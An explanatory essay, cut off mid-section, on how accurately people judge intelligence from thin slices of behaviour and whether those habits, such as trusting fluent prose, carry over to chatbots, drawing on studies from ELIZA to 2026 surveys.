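# How well folk judgments of intelligence transfer from people to language models

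## How do people judge one another's intelligence, and how accurately?

People judge one another's intelligence all the time, mostly without a test, whether they are interviewing someone or deciding which of two strangers to ask for directions. They usually infer abilities they have never observed from a small sample of behaviour, perhaps a few minutes of talk. Psychologists have compared such judgments with test scores and found that the judgments are better than chance, though often not by much.

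People now judge chatbots in much the same way. A chatbot is a language model used for conversation, and a language model is a system trained first to predict text and then to answer requests. After reading a few paragraphs from a chatbot, people form a view of what else it could do, relying on habits they developed by judging other people. Whether those habits also work for chatbots depends on why they work for people.

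### Measuring the accuracy of a guess

In the usual experiment, researchers film people, give them an intelligence test, and ask strangers to watch a short excerpt of each video and rate how intelligent the person seems. Psychologists call the excerpt a thin slice. Thin slices have no fixed maximum length, but most are under five minutes, according to *Capturing Behavior in Small Doses*, Murphy and Hall's (2021) review of the method. The researchers then correlate the ratings with the test scores. The correlation, r, is 0 when the two have no linear relation and 1 when ratings rise with scores in a perfectly straight line.

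Most readers will have little feel for what an r of 0.4 amounts to. It helps to ask how often a judge who meets two people at random would rank the abler one higher. If ratings and scores are jointly normal (roughly, if both follow a bell curve and the relation between them is a straight line with scatter), the answer is

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

with the arcsine in radians. The reasoning is short. Take the difference between the two people's scores, and the difference between their ratings. These differences also correlate at r, and the judge is right whenever they have the same sign. Now plot one difference against the other and slant the axes until the cloud of points is circular. Every direction from the centre is then equally likely, and the directions in which the signs agree fill two wedges, each with an angle of π/2 + arcsin(r), out of a full circle of 2π. At r = 0 the wedges are quarter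 circles and the judge does as well as a coin. At r = 0.4 the judge is right about 63 percent of the time, which still means getting more than one pair in three the wrong way round.

### The lens model

An overall correlation between ratings and measured intelligence doesn't show how judges arrived at their ratings. To study that, psychologists use the lens model, which grew out of Egon Brunswik's work on visual perception. Judges can't observe intelligence directly, so they infer it from cues such as vocabulary, speed of speech or eye contact. Researchers compute two correlations for each cue. Cue validity is the correlation between the cue and measured intelligence, and cue use is the correlation between the cue and the judges' ratings. If a single cue were the only link between intelligence and ratings, accuracy would be the product of the two, so a validity of 0.5 and a use of 0.6 would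 give an accuracy of 0.3. Judges can therefore go wrong by neglecting a valid cue or relying on an invalid one.

Fluent speech is a good example of a cue that people use even though it is invalid. The 211 college students surveyed for *Who's smart* (2001) believed that highly intelligent people talk faster, hesitate less and use fewer filler words. Judges seem to act on that belief. Gifford and Reynolds (2001), in *The Sounds and Sights of Intelligence*, tested how 13 audible and visible cues related to people's test scores and to strangers' ratings of their intelligence. Strangers rated more fluent speakers as more intelligent, but fluency was unrelated to test scores. Driebe, Sidari and colleagues (2021) cite this result in *Intelligence can be detected but is not found attractive* as a clear case of judges using an invalid cue.

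Driebe and colleagues suggest that humour may mislead people when they judge intelligence. In their experiment, women who found a man funny also tended to find him intelligent, yet the men's intelligence test scores did not predict how funny they seemed (r = -0.14, indistinguishable from zero in a sample of 88 men). The same small group of women gave both ratings, so part of the link may be a halo effect, in which one good impression colours the next. Even so, people could plausibly mistake wit for intelligence.

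There are also enough valid cues to make good judgment possible. Five of the cues that Gifford and Reynolds coded together accounted for nearly half the variance in measured intelligence, which corresponds to a correlation of just under 0.7. A judge who noticed exactly those five and weighted them perfectly would rank about three in four pairs of people correctly. That estimate is probably slightly too high, because weights fitted to one group of people usually do worse on the next. Test scores were much more strongly associated with auditory cues than with visual ones, and judges who only listened were more accurate than judges who listened and watched.

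### What strangers achieve

Borkenau and colleagues (2004), in *Thin slices of behavior as cues of personality and intelligence*, compared 600 people's intelligence test scores with ratings of their intelligence from 15 filmed episodes each. The ratings strongly predicted the scores. Personality ratings were compared with reports by people who knew the targets well, and they matched those reports better when based on more episodes, though there was little gain beyond six. Some situations were also far more revealing than others. Reading aloud was one of the most revealing, even though readers don't choose the words, since raters can learn something from whether a reader stumbles over an unfamiliar term.

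Driebe and colleagues borrowed that task. They gave 88 young men eight tests and filmed them reading difficult newspaper headlines aloud, miming a word, and trying to make the experimenter laugh. Sixteen women watched the clips and rated the men's intelligence. The women's average rating correlated with the test scores at 0.34, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.14 to 0.51. Averaging makes the judges look more accurate than they are individually, because their errors partly cancel out. For a single woman, the correlation was 0.22, even after a correction for error in the tests.

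In a second experiment, the same team replaced film with live conversation. They had 763 first-year students go on three-minute speed dates, rate each other's intelligence, and take a 20-item vocabulary test. The correlation between ratings and test scores fell to 0.12, even after averaging each person's ratings across partners. The drop could have several causes: the students were probably similar in ability, the test was short and covered only vocabulary, and speed dates don't require anyone to do a set task such as reading a difficult headline. The last matters most for everyday judgment, because people in conversation can choose their topics and avoid whatever would show their limits.

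People judge intelligence more accurately after longer acquaintance. *Predicting Intellectual Ability and Scholastic Outcomes with a Single Item* (2014) uses ratings of children's "high intellectual capacity" at age three or four, made by preschool teachers who had worked with them for at least five months. The ratings correlated at 0.69 with the children's IQ at eleven and at 0.67 with their IQ at eighteen. They also helped to predict later IQ even when the children's test results at four were taken into account, so the teachers had noticed something the early test missed. Three trained teachers rated each child at each age, which again helps, but averaging can't explain the whole gap between 0.69 and 0.12.

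The formula above turns these correlations into the following rates of success, with 50 percent as chance.

| Judges and their evidence | Correlation with test score | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Speed-dating partners, three minutes of talk (averaged) | 0.12 | 54% |
| One woman, three short videos | 0.22 | 57% |
| Sixteen women, the same videos (averaged) | 0.34 | 61% |
| Preschool teachers, five months or more, against IQ at eleven | 0.69 | 74% |

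Some people judge intelligence more accurately than others. Christoph Heine and colleagues studied these differences in "The good judge of intelligence", which Hedrih (2026) reports in *Intelligent people are better judges of the intelligence of others*. They showed 198 people 50 one-minute videos of people reading a weather report, describing a recent pleasant experience, explaining the word "symmetry" or acting in a short role-play. Viewers were more accurate if they were more intelligent, better at perceiving emotions or more satisfied with their lives. Empathy, openness and gender made no difference. The good judges stood out by relying on how clearly the speakers articulated, which words they used and what they said. This suggests that people need some intelligence to recognise it in others, at least when the evidence lies in the content of what someone says. Most of the viewers were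 students, many of them in psychology, so the average level of skill may not carry over to the public.

### Judging from words alone

Nearly all of this research concerns people whom the judge can see or hear. Text chat has neither face nor voice, so its nearest equivalent in the older studies is a transcript. Gifford and Reynolds included a transcript-only condition as a control, for comparison with judges who had sound, pictures or both. Judges who have only a transcript may do poorly. The introduction to *Predicting Intellectual Ability and Scholastic Outcomes with a Single Item* cites an experiment in which people who read only transcripts of social interactions judged intelligence inaccurately, while people who also had nonverbal cues did better than chance.

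Taking away the voice lowers the ratings as well. Schroeder and Epley (2015), in *The Sound of Intellect*, filmed 18 business students making a short pitch to the employer they most wanted to work for. They then had 162 museum visitors watch a pitch, listen to it or read the transcript. On a scale from -5 to 5, listeners rated the candidates' intellect at 0.91 on average and readers rated it at -0.70, a difference of more than half a standard deviation for the same words. Adding the picture to the sound did not measurably change the ratings. Ratings also rose when actors read out pitches that candidates had written, so the voice did not have to be the candidate's own. The study did not measure accuracy, because Schroeder and Epley did not test the candidates' intelligence.

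Written words can reveal how much someone knows about a subject. Bower, Han and colleagues (2024), in *How experts and novices judge other people's knowledgeability from language use*, got a much more favourable result on a narrower question, whether people can tell which of two writers knows more about a subject. They recruited 100 people online to describe pictures from subjects such as basketball, Greek mythology and classic rock, and to answer 30 multiple-choice questions on each subject. The descriptions had a median length of seven words. Another 160 people then read what two of the writers had said about the same picture and guessed which of them had scored higher on the questions. They were right 65 percent of the time with one description from each writer and 74 percent of the time with twelve. The practical ceiling was 79 percent, the accuracy possible for someone who had already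 seen each writer's results on half the questions.

By the formula above, 65 percent corresponds to a correlation of about 0.45, twice what a single judge achieved with video. But this task was easier. The writers were told to show any specific knowledge they had, and each had picked two of the subjects as strengths and received two others at random, which widened the gaps between them. Most importantly, the judges were estimating knowledge of a subject from statements about that subject, so they didn't have to infer general intelligence from a remark about basketball. Text can therefore be a good guide to what someone knows about the subject being discussed and still be a poor guide to their overall intelligence.

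The judges in this experiment relied mainly on specific detail, such as a name, a title or a fact that the picture did not show. This cue was valid, since the number of specific statements correlated with the writer's knowledge at 0.45. Writers who got over 90 percent of the questions right made about three times as many specific statements as those who got under half right. There was no good evidence that knowledgeable writers used more words.

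Judges who knew the subject well treated false details differently from those who didn't. Bower and colleagues fitted one equation to estimate what details were worth as evidence and another to estimate how much credit judges gave them. By the first equation's weights, a false specific statement was worth almost nothing (-0.04 in log-odds, against 0.22 for a true one). By the second's, a judge who answered 90 percent of the questions correctly gave a false statement almost no credit, while a judge who answered only half correctly gave it about 0.14, a little under half the credit that judge gave a true one. Novices can tell that a statement is specific but often can't check whether it is true.

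Among these writers the novice's shortcut did little harm, because only about 14 percent of specific statements were false. Bower and colleagues point out that this low rate limits what their experiment can establish, and they name text from generative AI as a case where fluency and detail may mislead. A cue's validity depends on the population that produces it, so a cue that judges have learned from one population may not hold in another.

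People seem to want to judge intelligence by the content of what others say. *An investigation of self-rated cues believed to influence the judgment of intelligence* asked 467 British participants to rate 29 possible cues to a stranger's intelligence, and they rated knowledge highest and physical cues lowest. However, knowledge is also the cue that people most need some knowledge of their own to judge.

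### Why one correct answer is informative

A judge who knows little about a subject can also draw on a sense of which questions are hard. Dubourg, Dheilly and colleagues (2025), in *Using the Nested Structure of Knowledge to Infer What Others Know*, start from the idea that human knowledge might be nested, meaning that people who know rare facts about a subject tend to know the common ones too, while people who know only a little tend to know only what most others know. This pattern isn't logically necessary. The height of the world's 26th highest mountain is no harder to understand than Everest's, and someone could in principle know the first without knowing the second.

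To test the idea, they asked 848 American adults 15 questions on superheroes, American history or astronomy. They arranged each set of answers in a grid of people against questions and compared it with 500 shuffled grids that kept each question's difficulty and the participants' average accuracy. The real grids were more nested than the shuffled ones in all three subjects, on two standard measures from ecology, where the concept of nestedness comes from. A database of nearly three million answers from more than 42,000 people had the same pattern.

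The participants knew this, at least implicitly. Before taking the quiz, each of them learned that another person had answered a particular question correctly. They estimated how many people in a hundred would get that question right, then guessed which of the other 14 questions the same person had also got right. Forty-nine percent of participants came within two points of the correct total, compared with 23 percent expected by chance. When Dubourg and colleagues averaged the guesses for each question, the correlation between estimated and actual knowledge was 0.86. For the least knowledgeable 30 percent of participants it was still 0.75, although they could answer only about one in fifteen of the American history questions themselves.

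Inferring this much from one correct answer depends on two conditions. The judge must be able to estimate human difficulty, meaning the share of people who fail a question or, for longer tasks, the time a skilled person needs. The person being judged must also find roughly the same things hard as everyone else does. If that person had learned facts in a random order, a correct answer to the hardest question would not help the judge predict whether they could answer the easiest one.

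Dubourg and colleagues found in the large database that nestedness is weaker across subjects than within them. Someone who knows an obscure fact about astronomy very probably knows the order of the planets, but a judge would need other evidence to conclude that the same person knows any American history.

### The general factor

The support comes from a well-known pattern in mental test scores. When a large group of people take a varied set of tests, their scores tend to correlate positively, so people who do well on vocabulary also tend to do somewhat better than average on reasoning. The general factor, or g, is the single dimension that accounts for much of this shared variation. Researchers often extract it with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the test scores that captures the most total variance.

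The eight tests that Driebe and colleagues gave to their 88 men included measures of reaction time, vocabulary and general knowledge. The first component, the single dimension that captures the most variance, accounted for 37 percent of it. That share would be about 12.5 percent if the tests had nothing in common (slightly more in a small sample, by chance) and 100 percent if they all measured exactly the same thing. If we assume for simplicity that every pair of tests has the same correlation, c, the first component's share is (1 + 7c)/8, so a share of 37 percent implies that c is about 0.28.

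With a correlation of 0.28, a judge who knew which of two men did better on one test could name the better one on a second test about 59 percent of the time. A single test is a better guide to a person's general level. Each test would correlate with the general factor at about 0.61, the square root of 0.37, which gives the right order for roughly 71 percent of pairs. This second figure is somewhat too high, because each test is part of the factor. Nearly all the men had finished at least high school, and a narrow range of ability tends to lower such correlations, so both percentages would probably be higher in the general population.

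This gives people a modest reason to generalise from one ability to another. An employer who hires a good writer can reasonably hope for a decent analyst too, but will often be disappointed. The evidence for this comes from people, and the general factor summarises how scores vary across a particular population. There would be no general factor in a population where those who excelled at one thing were only average at everything else. Whether the abilities of language models vary together in a similar way is an empirical question that cannot be settled with human test scores.

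### Three assumptions

A judge who moves from a few minutes of talk to an estimate of someone's intelligence is relying on three assumptions, usually without noticing any of them:

1. Speech reveals ability. What people say, and how they say it, correlates with what they can do, because good content is normally hard to produce without the ability that it displays.
2. People share an order of difficulty. A task that most people find hard is probably hard for this person too, so success on it is good evidence of success on easier tasks of the same kind.
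3. Abilities go together. Someone who does well at one kind of task will, on average, do better than other people at different kinds.

People's speech usually reflects their ability, their knowledge usually follows a common order of difficulty, and their abilities usually go together, but each of these patterns can fail without the others. An actor delivering a physicist's lines breaks the link between speech and ability, but may be ordinary in every other respect. A savant, in an example from Dubourg and colleagues, may have very rare knowledge but lack much that is common, which breaks the usual order of difficulty. A brilliant chess player who is hopeless with words is an exception to the rule that abilities go together, even if the player's chess follows the normal order from easy to hard. Such cases are rare enough among people that a judge can ignore them with little loss of accuracy.

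## How much ability and mind do people credit chatbots with?

The first chatbot, ELIZA, had almost none of the abilities that its users saw in it. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, developed it between 1964 and 1966, according to a history of the field in IEEE Spectrum. Users typed a sentence, and the program scanned it for keywords such as "you". Each keyword had a list of templates for splitting the sentence into pieces, and each template had rules for turning those pieces into a reply.

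*ELIZA* (Weizenbaum, 1966) gives the example of a user who types "It seems that you hate me". One template for the keyword "you" matches any number of words, then "you", then any number of words, then "me", so "hate" is the third of four pieces. The template's rule prints "What makes you think I", then the third piece, then "you", which produces the reply "What makes you think I hate you". The program would do the same with a nonsense word in place of "hate". If it finds no keyword, it prints a stock remark or brings back a phrase from earlier in the conversation.

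Those recycled phrases could look like insight. In Weizenbaum's sample conversation, a user mentions coming only because a boyfriend insisted, and later describes a father who is afraid of everybody. When asked what else comes to mind, the user answers "Bullies", and ELIZA responds with a question about whether that has anything to do with the boyfriend. ELIZA produced the question because it had no keyword for "bullies" and fell back on an earlier phrase. From a therapist, the same question would suggest close listening and a hunch about the user's relationships.

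Weizenbaum gave ELIZA a psychotherapist's manner because a therapist can ask naive questions without seeming ignorant. A patient who mentions a long boat ride and hears "Tell me about boats" assumes that the therapist has a purpose in asking. Weizenbaum pointed out that this assumption comes from the speaker, who goes on to credit the other party with "background knowledge, insights and reasoning ability". That is usually reasonable between people, but users supplied most of the intelligence in their conversations with ELIZA.

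Users confided in ELIZA and wanted to do so in private. According to a much-repeated story, Weizenbaum's secretary was outraged to learn that he could read her conversations. Peters (2026), in *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?*, recalls that Weizenbaum came to regard users' readiness to see understanding in the program as "powerful delusional thinking". That judgment may be too harsh, because the evidence is anecdotal and wanting privacy doesn't show that users thought ELIZA understood them, since people also want to keep their diaries private.

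People also behave socially towards machines they know are machines. In the 1990s Clifford Nass and colleagues at Stanford University summed up their experiments on this with the phrase "computers are social actors". In one experiment, people who had worked with a computer rated its performance more kindly when that computer asked for the rating than when they gave the rating on a different one. They were being polite to it, although they denied that they would do this. Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025), in *From tools to thieves*, cite this research as a reason to distrust what people say about how human a machine seems to them. It is equally a reason to be careful about inferring beliefs from behaviour, since saying "please" to a chatbot may be habit, and ELIZA's users may have confided in it without holding any view about its mind.

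### What people say chatbots can do

Surveys about chatbots ask about two things, the capacity to think, reason and plan, and the capacity to feel. Some people credit chatbots with feeling, or something close to it. The Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026) at Elon University surveyed 1,000 Americans who use AI for social or emotional purposes. It found that 36 percent agreed that AI cares about their well-being, and 43 percent agreed that it understands them as a person. The survey included only these users, so the results are little evidence of what other people believe.

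Users in general are more willing to credit language models with intelligence. In January 2025, Rainie (2025), in *Close encounters of the AI kind*, asked a representative sample of 500 American users how smart the models they used were compared with themselves. Twenty-six percent said the models were a lot smarter, 23 percent a little smarter and 18 percent about as smart. The remaining third thought the models were less smart or didn't know. When Rainie and Anderson (2026), in *Human Purpose in Peril*, surveyed 1,163 users in May 2026, the share who considered models smarter than themselves had risen from 49 to 56 percent. The rise is slightly larger than sampling error would usually produce. But models had improved a great deal in those sixteen months and many more people had started using them, so the share could have risen without anyone judging models more generously.

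"Smarter" seems to mean something fairly limited here. Rainie and Anderson also asked users how often chatbots have better ideas than they do. Among those who gave chatbots any credit, the most common answers were "some of the time" (31 percent) and "a small amount of the time" (30 percent). In a June 2026 YouGov poll of American workers, only 23 percent thought AI probably or definitely could do their own job as well as they do, while 29 percent thought this about most other people's jobs. Workers and chatbot users are different groups, and most jobs involve more than thinking, but people can evidently call a model smarter than themselves without expecting it to do their jobs as well.

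People also have a rough idea of AI's capability profile, meaning its pattern of strengths and weaknesses across kinds of task. In July 2026 YouGov asked 1,110 American adults to compare AI with humans at answering three types of question:

| Questions that require | AI is better | AI is worse |
|---|---|---|
| Factual knowledge | 44% | 18% |
| Complex reasoning | 33% | 28% |
| Creativity | 25% | 37% |

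Thirty-three percent of respondents said AI was better than the average person at thinking in general, and 29 percent said it was worse, a gap no larger than the poll's four-point margin of error.

Many of these questions refer to "AI" without defining it. In February 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) asked Americans what type of AI first came to mind. Chatbots were the most common answer, but only 29 percent gave it, and 8 percent thought of robots or science fiction. Rainie's question about the models people use is therefore better evidence about chatbots than YouGov's, even though his sample was less than half the size.

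### Metaphors for AI

Cheng and colleagues studied people's views less directly, by asking them to complete the sentence "AI is like ...". They collected about 1,000 answers a month from American adults in twelve of the months between May 2023 and August 2024, and kept 11,790 after removing any that looked machine-written. The most common comparisons were with a tool, a brain and a search engine, each making up about a tenth of the total. Three percent of people chose a teacher, 1 percent a god and 0.5 percent a thief.

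The team then scored each metaphor for human-likeness by replacing "AI" with a pronoun and using a language model to estimate whether "he" or "she" was more probable than "it". "He is a teacher" is a more probable sentence than "It is a teacher", so the teacher metaphor counts as human-like. They scored warmth and competence by measuring how close each metaphor's wording was to lists of words that people associate with those traits.

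Over the period, human-likeness rose by 34 percent and warmth by 41 percent, while competence fell by 8 percent, so a chatbot can evidently come to seem more like a person without seeming more able. Comparisons with teachers, friends and assistants became more common, and comparisons with computers and search engines became less common. Developers were releasing much stronger models at the time, so the fall in competence is odd if the metaphors track what people think AI can do. Across individual metaphors, human-likeness correlated with slightly higher warmth (r = 0.17) and, if anything, slightly lower competence (r = -0.07).

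However, the scoring is crude. It classed "Shoddy thief" as warm, along with an answer describing a word-predicting computer with no understanding. With a thousand answers a month, random errors like these should mostly cancel out. But a change in the phrases people pick up from advertising or the news would not cancel out, and it could be mistaken for a change in belief.

### Presenting models as companions

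Surveys can't show what causes people to credit models with more or less. Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, ran a randomised experiment on one possible cause, the way other people describe the models. In November 2024 they recruited 470 American adults who knew little about AI, and assigned them at random to watch one of three videos or none. The videos ran for less than five minutes and had the same narrator, introduction and account of how models learn from data. They differed in one part:

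- The machine video explained how a model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word.
- The tool video listed uses for models and gave tips on writing instructions.
- The companion video compared talking to a model with talking to a close friend who truly cares, and ended by calling models "social and intelligent beings".

The companion script is close to real advertising. Peters notes that Replika's makers market the companion chatbot as an "empathetic friend" but state on a help page that it is not sentient.

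Participants then rated current language models on 40 capacities, from 1 ("not at all capable") to 7 ("highly capable"). Chen and colleagues sorted the capacities with factor analysis, which groups items that tend to receive high or low ratings from the same people. The analysis produced three groups, which they named cognitive, emotional and physiological.

| Group of capacities | Companion video | Everyone else | Difference |
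|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive | 5.00 | 4.47 | 0.53 |
| Emotional | 2.15 | 1.62 | 0.53 |
| Physiological | 1.14 | 1.12 | 0.02 |

The companion video, which told viewers that a model truly cares about them, raised the cognitive and emotional ratings by about half a point each and did not change the bodily ones. Its viewers still rated models' emotional capacities near the bottom of the scale. They judged models somewhat more human-like (2.62 against 2.15) but did not trust them more. Trust in models' output was highest among viewers of the tool video, at 4.77, compared with 4.31 among companion viewers.

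The machine and tool videos did not measurably change the ratings of mental capacities. Weizenbaum would have expected the machine video to lower them. He wrote in 1966 that a program loses its magic once its workings are explained in plain language, because the observer thinks "I could have written that". This is true of his chatbot ELIZA. But a short account of next-word prediction is unlikely to make anyone think they could have written a language model, and it doesn't explain how predicting words produces a good answer to a hard question.

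Some of the companion effect may be compliance, because the instructions told viewers to rate models based on their prior experience and what they had just learned in the video. Viewers who repeated the script were therefore doing as asked. The effect remained when Chen and colleagues dropped the five capacities mentioned in the companion video, which suggests that viewers also drew their own conclusions. Ratings of bodily capacities stayed flat, which is some evidence against a general tendency to say yes, but it is weak because the script gave no hint that models have bodies.

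The effect appeared again in a second experiment, run in August 2025 with 604 new participants and ten of the capacities. Cognitive ratings were lower overall than nine months earlier (5.22 against 5.58), while emotional ratings barely changed. Chen and colleagues suggest that growing familiarity may explain the drop. However, they screened the first group for little knowledge of AI and the second for frequency of AI use, so the two groups may have differed from the start.

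### Feeling that one understands

People who watched any of the three videos were more confident in their ratings than people who watched none (4.95 against 4.47 on a seven-point scale). The videos described models very differently, so they can't all have improved people's understanding equally, but they all seem to have made viewers feel that they understood models better.

Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner argue in *The Human Black-Box* (2022) that people have a similar sense of understanding one another, and that it is partly an illusion. An onlooker can't see the process behind either a doctor's diagnosis or an algorithm's. But the onlooker can imagine making the diagnosis, and assumes that the doctor reasoned in much the same way. People project their own reasoning less readily onto an algorithm, so only the algorithm seems opaque. On this account, people's sense of understanding partly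 reflects how easily they can put themselves in the other's place, whether or not the other works as they imagine.

Their argument concerns algorithms that make decisions, and chatbots fit it awkwardly because they also give reasons in ordinary language and in the first person. If that is enough to set off the projection, people will feel that they understand a chatbot much as they understand a colleague, but with less justification, because a colleague's mind resembles their own. Presenting the same system as a machine might remove this feeling without reducing what people know about it. This extension is a conjecture, but researchers could test it by asking people to explain a chatbot's answer step by step and checking whether they remain confident that they understand it.

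### What an answer is worth

Someone who calls a chatbot intelligent may mean that it gets hard questions right, that it has a mind, or only what people mean when they call a phone "smart". In *Six misconceptions about large language models*, Lin (2026) separates task competence from agency, and "intelligent" can refer to either. A respondent who means only competence may be speaking literally, and be right, without attributing any mental life to the system. Rainie's wording adds to the uncertainty. He found that 39 percent of users said their main model "shows the capacity to think and reason" at least some of the time, but for several other traits he asked what it "seems" or "acts like". A person can agree that a model acts as if it understands while being sure that it doesn't.

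People also have reasons to give an answer they don't believe. Peters lists ten attitudes that could lead someone to say a chatbot is conscious, and observes that much of the analysis also applies to other human traits. Respondents may say what they think the researcher expects, or show loyalty to a group. They may be playing along, as people do with a cartoon character. They may also accept a claim as a working assumption without judging it to be true, as engineers do with Newtonian mechanics.

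Partisan loyalty shows in YouGov's July poll. Americans rated AI above the average person at thinking by a margin of 4 points, but above Democrats by 13 and above Republicans by 15. Those margins are hard to reconcile as literal estimates, given how many Americans belong to one party or the other. They make sense if many respondents used the question to insult the other side, and YouGov found that people rated the opposing party down more than they rated their own up. Fifty-two percent said AI was better at thinking than Donald Trump, but that probably reflects Trump's popularity more than opinions of AI.

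Asking the same people about many specific capacities removes some of the doubt. Chen and colleagues' emotional group included having thoughts, having intentions, holding beliefs and being self-aware, none of which is an emotion in the usual sense. Together with free will, these averaged only 2.14 in the first experiment. Reasoning, knowing, remembering, doing computations and having intelligence averaged 5.58. So people will say that a model reasons and is intelligent while largely denying that it has thoughts, which is what one would expect if they mean competence at tasks. (Computation inflates the second figure, since a person who says that a computer computes has attributed nothing mental to it.)

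These low averages seem to conflict with two surveys that Peters cites, in which most participants said ChatGPT was conscious. Differences in scoring may explain part of the gap. One researcher might count a 2 on a seven-point scale as a yes, because the participant attributed a little of the capacity to the chatbot, while another might average it in as a low score.

Random assignment also helps, because if everyone uses "know" loosely, ratings rise by about the same amount in every group and the effect cancels out when researchers compare the groups. The comparison can still be skewed if the treatment itself leads participants to talk more loosely, as a video that describes models as understanding people might.

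Researchers can also test whether people's attributions change with evidence, as beliefs normally should. In their second experiment, Chen and colleagues had some participants work through eight factual questions with answers from a fictitious model before rating what models can do. Half of the answers were wrong, and half contradicted themselves. Among people who had seen the companion video, those who worked through the questions first gave cognitive ratings of 5.41, compared with 5.83 for those who rated first. The tool group showed a similar drop, and emotional ratings did not change. This fits the idea that cognitive ratings are partly estimates of performance. The evidence is weak, though, because the comparison was exploratory and the effect was not reliable across all the video groups together.

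Peters suggests implicit association tests, which time how quickly people pair chatbots with words such as "unaware". The speed of a pairing may show that an attitude is divided, but it could also reflect how often the words appear together. Checking whether people reason and act on what they say is more informative. The companion video raised the ability that viewers credited to models, yet they adopted the fictitious model's answers no more often than other participants did. Researchers can also ask people to predict which questions a model will answer correctly and pay them for accuracy, which would show whether someone who calls a chatbot brilliant expects it to get school arithmetic right.

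## Does fluent, confident writing inflate judgments of what a model knows?

A clear written explanation is usually good evidence that the writer understands the subject. Explaining something well takes knowledge and effort, and people without the knowledge tend to be vague or contradict themselves. Gifford and Reynolds found that smooth speech is a much poorer sign of ability, but word choice in writing is some evidence of it. *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity* (Oppenheimer, 2006) cites research in which students who used more long words in class assignments also had better exam grades and higher scores on the SAT, an American college admissions test.

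A chatbot's prose is weaker evidence of knowledge than a person's, because a language model writes about equally well whether or not its answer is right. The strength of a cue depends on how much more often it comes with a right answer than with a wrong one. Suppose that students explain an answer clearly 80 percent of the time when they know it and 20 percent of the time when they are guessing. A reader who started with even odds that a student knows the answer should raise them to four to one after reading a clear explanation. If a model explains itself clearly 99 percent of the time when it is right and 98 percent of the time when it is wrong, a clear explanation should raise the odds that it is right from even to only about 1.01 to one. These numbers are invented, but a reader who judges a model's explanations like a student's will make roughly this mistake, treating clarity as strong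 evidence when it is very weak.

### Language and thought

In *Dissociating language and thought in large language models*, Mahowald, Blank and colleagues (2023) call it a fallacy to assume that being good at language means being good at thought. They distinguish two kinds of competence. Formal linguistic competence means getting the form of language right, such as knowing which strings can be words and how words combine into sentences. Functional linguistic competence means using language to do things in the world, which also takes reasoning, factual knowledge, keeping track of a situation and understanding other people. A model that writes "The dogs in my bedroom is asleep" has made a formal error. If it writes "Arthur doesn't own a dog. The dog is brown.", the error is functional, because both sentences are grammatical but don't make sense together.

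The argument for separating language from reasoning draws on evidence from the human brain. In imaging studies, a network of areas in the frontal and temporal lobes responds when people hear, read or produce sentences, but not when they do arithmetic, follow a logical argument or read computer code. People with global aphasia, who have lost nearly all their language, can still play chess and solve arithmetic problems.

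A fluent chatbot that reasons badly would be more like a person with semantic dementia than a person with aphasia, who can lose language and still think. People with semantic dementia can still speak, but they lose knowledge of the world. They may no longer know that pumpkins are usually orange, even when they are tested with pictures. Listeners rarely meet such people, so they can normally ignore these cases when judging what a speaker knows.

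Mahowald and colleagues concluded that models had nearly human formal competence in English and patchy functional competence. GPT-3, for instance, could add two-digit numbers but did badly with three-digit ones.

Some critics doubt that language and thought are so sharply distinct. *The Quo Vadis of the Relationship between Language and Large Language Models* (2023) objects that the two could use different mechanisms in an adult brain without having developed separately. *Large Language Models* (2023), another reply, treats the distinction as useful whether or not one accepts its basis in the brain. That seems right for judging chatbots, where it only matters whether a chatbot can write well without reasoning well.

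Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, looked for the division inside models. For ten tasks in five models, they searched for circuits, which are small parts of the network that can still do a task when researchers disable the rest. Circuits for formal tasks overlapped little with circuits for functional tasks, but also little with each other, so there was no single language network like the brain's. However, a circuit for one formal task did better at other formal tasks than at functional ones.

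The failures that Mahowald and colleagues listed date from 2024 or earlier and no longer describe the best models. Hanna and colleagues noted in 2025 that intensive post-training, the training that follows next-word prediction, had markedly improved reasoning. By late 2026 the leading models can solve formal problems that would defeat most specialists, so someone who infers from fluent prose that a chatbot can reason will now often be right. This is arguably what one would expect from the original argument. Mahowald and colleagues thought that predicting words would produce formal competence but that functional competence might need something more, and much of the progress did come from further training.

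Better reasoning doesn't make fluency a better cue. A model that is right 95 percent of the time deserves more trust than one that is right 60 percent of the time, but either model's wrong answers may read as well as its right ones. Fluency is also no longer much help in telling models apart. Mahowald and colleagues compare how successive systems completed the phrase "The meaning of life is". A network from the mid-2010s produced ungrammatical nonsense and GPT-2 produced grammatical sentences that made little sense, so a reader could have ranked those two by their prose. GPT-3 and GPT-4 both produced text that a person might have written, although GPT-4 was far more capable.

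### Easy reading and long words

Processing fluency is psychologists' term for how easily people read or understand something. Oppenheimer lists earlier experiments in which greater fluency made people more likely to judge a statement true, and more confident in their judgments. If fluency has the same effect on judgments of chatbots, their usual clear, orderly paragraphs will make the content seem more reliable than it is.

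Impressive vocabulary is a different cue, and it can work against the writer. Of 110 Stanford undergraduates, 86 percent admitted they had used complicated language to make an essay sound more valid or intelligent. In one experiment testing whether this works, Oppenheimer replaced every noun, verb and adjective in six personal statements for graduate school with its longest suitable thesaurus synonym. On a scale from -7 (confident rejection) to 7 (confident acceptance), students rated the original essays 0.67 on average and the rewritten ones -2.1.

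Swapping words mechanically could have made the essays worse, so Oppenheimer also did the reverse, replacing long words in a sociology dissertation abstract with shorter ones. Readers of the simplified version rated the writer as more intelligent, at 4.80 on a seven-point scale compared with 4.26 for the original. Students also thought Descartes more intelligent when they read the simpler of two translations. These experiments were small and their results were close to the conventional threshold for statistical significance, but in each one the simpler text made its writer seem more intelligent. Part of the effect seems to come from reading difficulty, since it shrank when Oppenheimer controlled for how hard people found each text.

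Long words can therefore be a valid cue to a writer's ability, even though readers mark writers down for using them needlessly. Impressive-sounding writing may influence automatic judges' ratings more than people's. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that reward models, which are programs trained to imitate human ratings, favoured jargon and vague statements more than people did.

### The calibration gap

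In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested whether readers can tell a model's good answers from its bad ones, which ratings of intelligence don't show. They compared readers' confidence in the model's answers with the model's own confidence.

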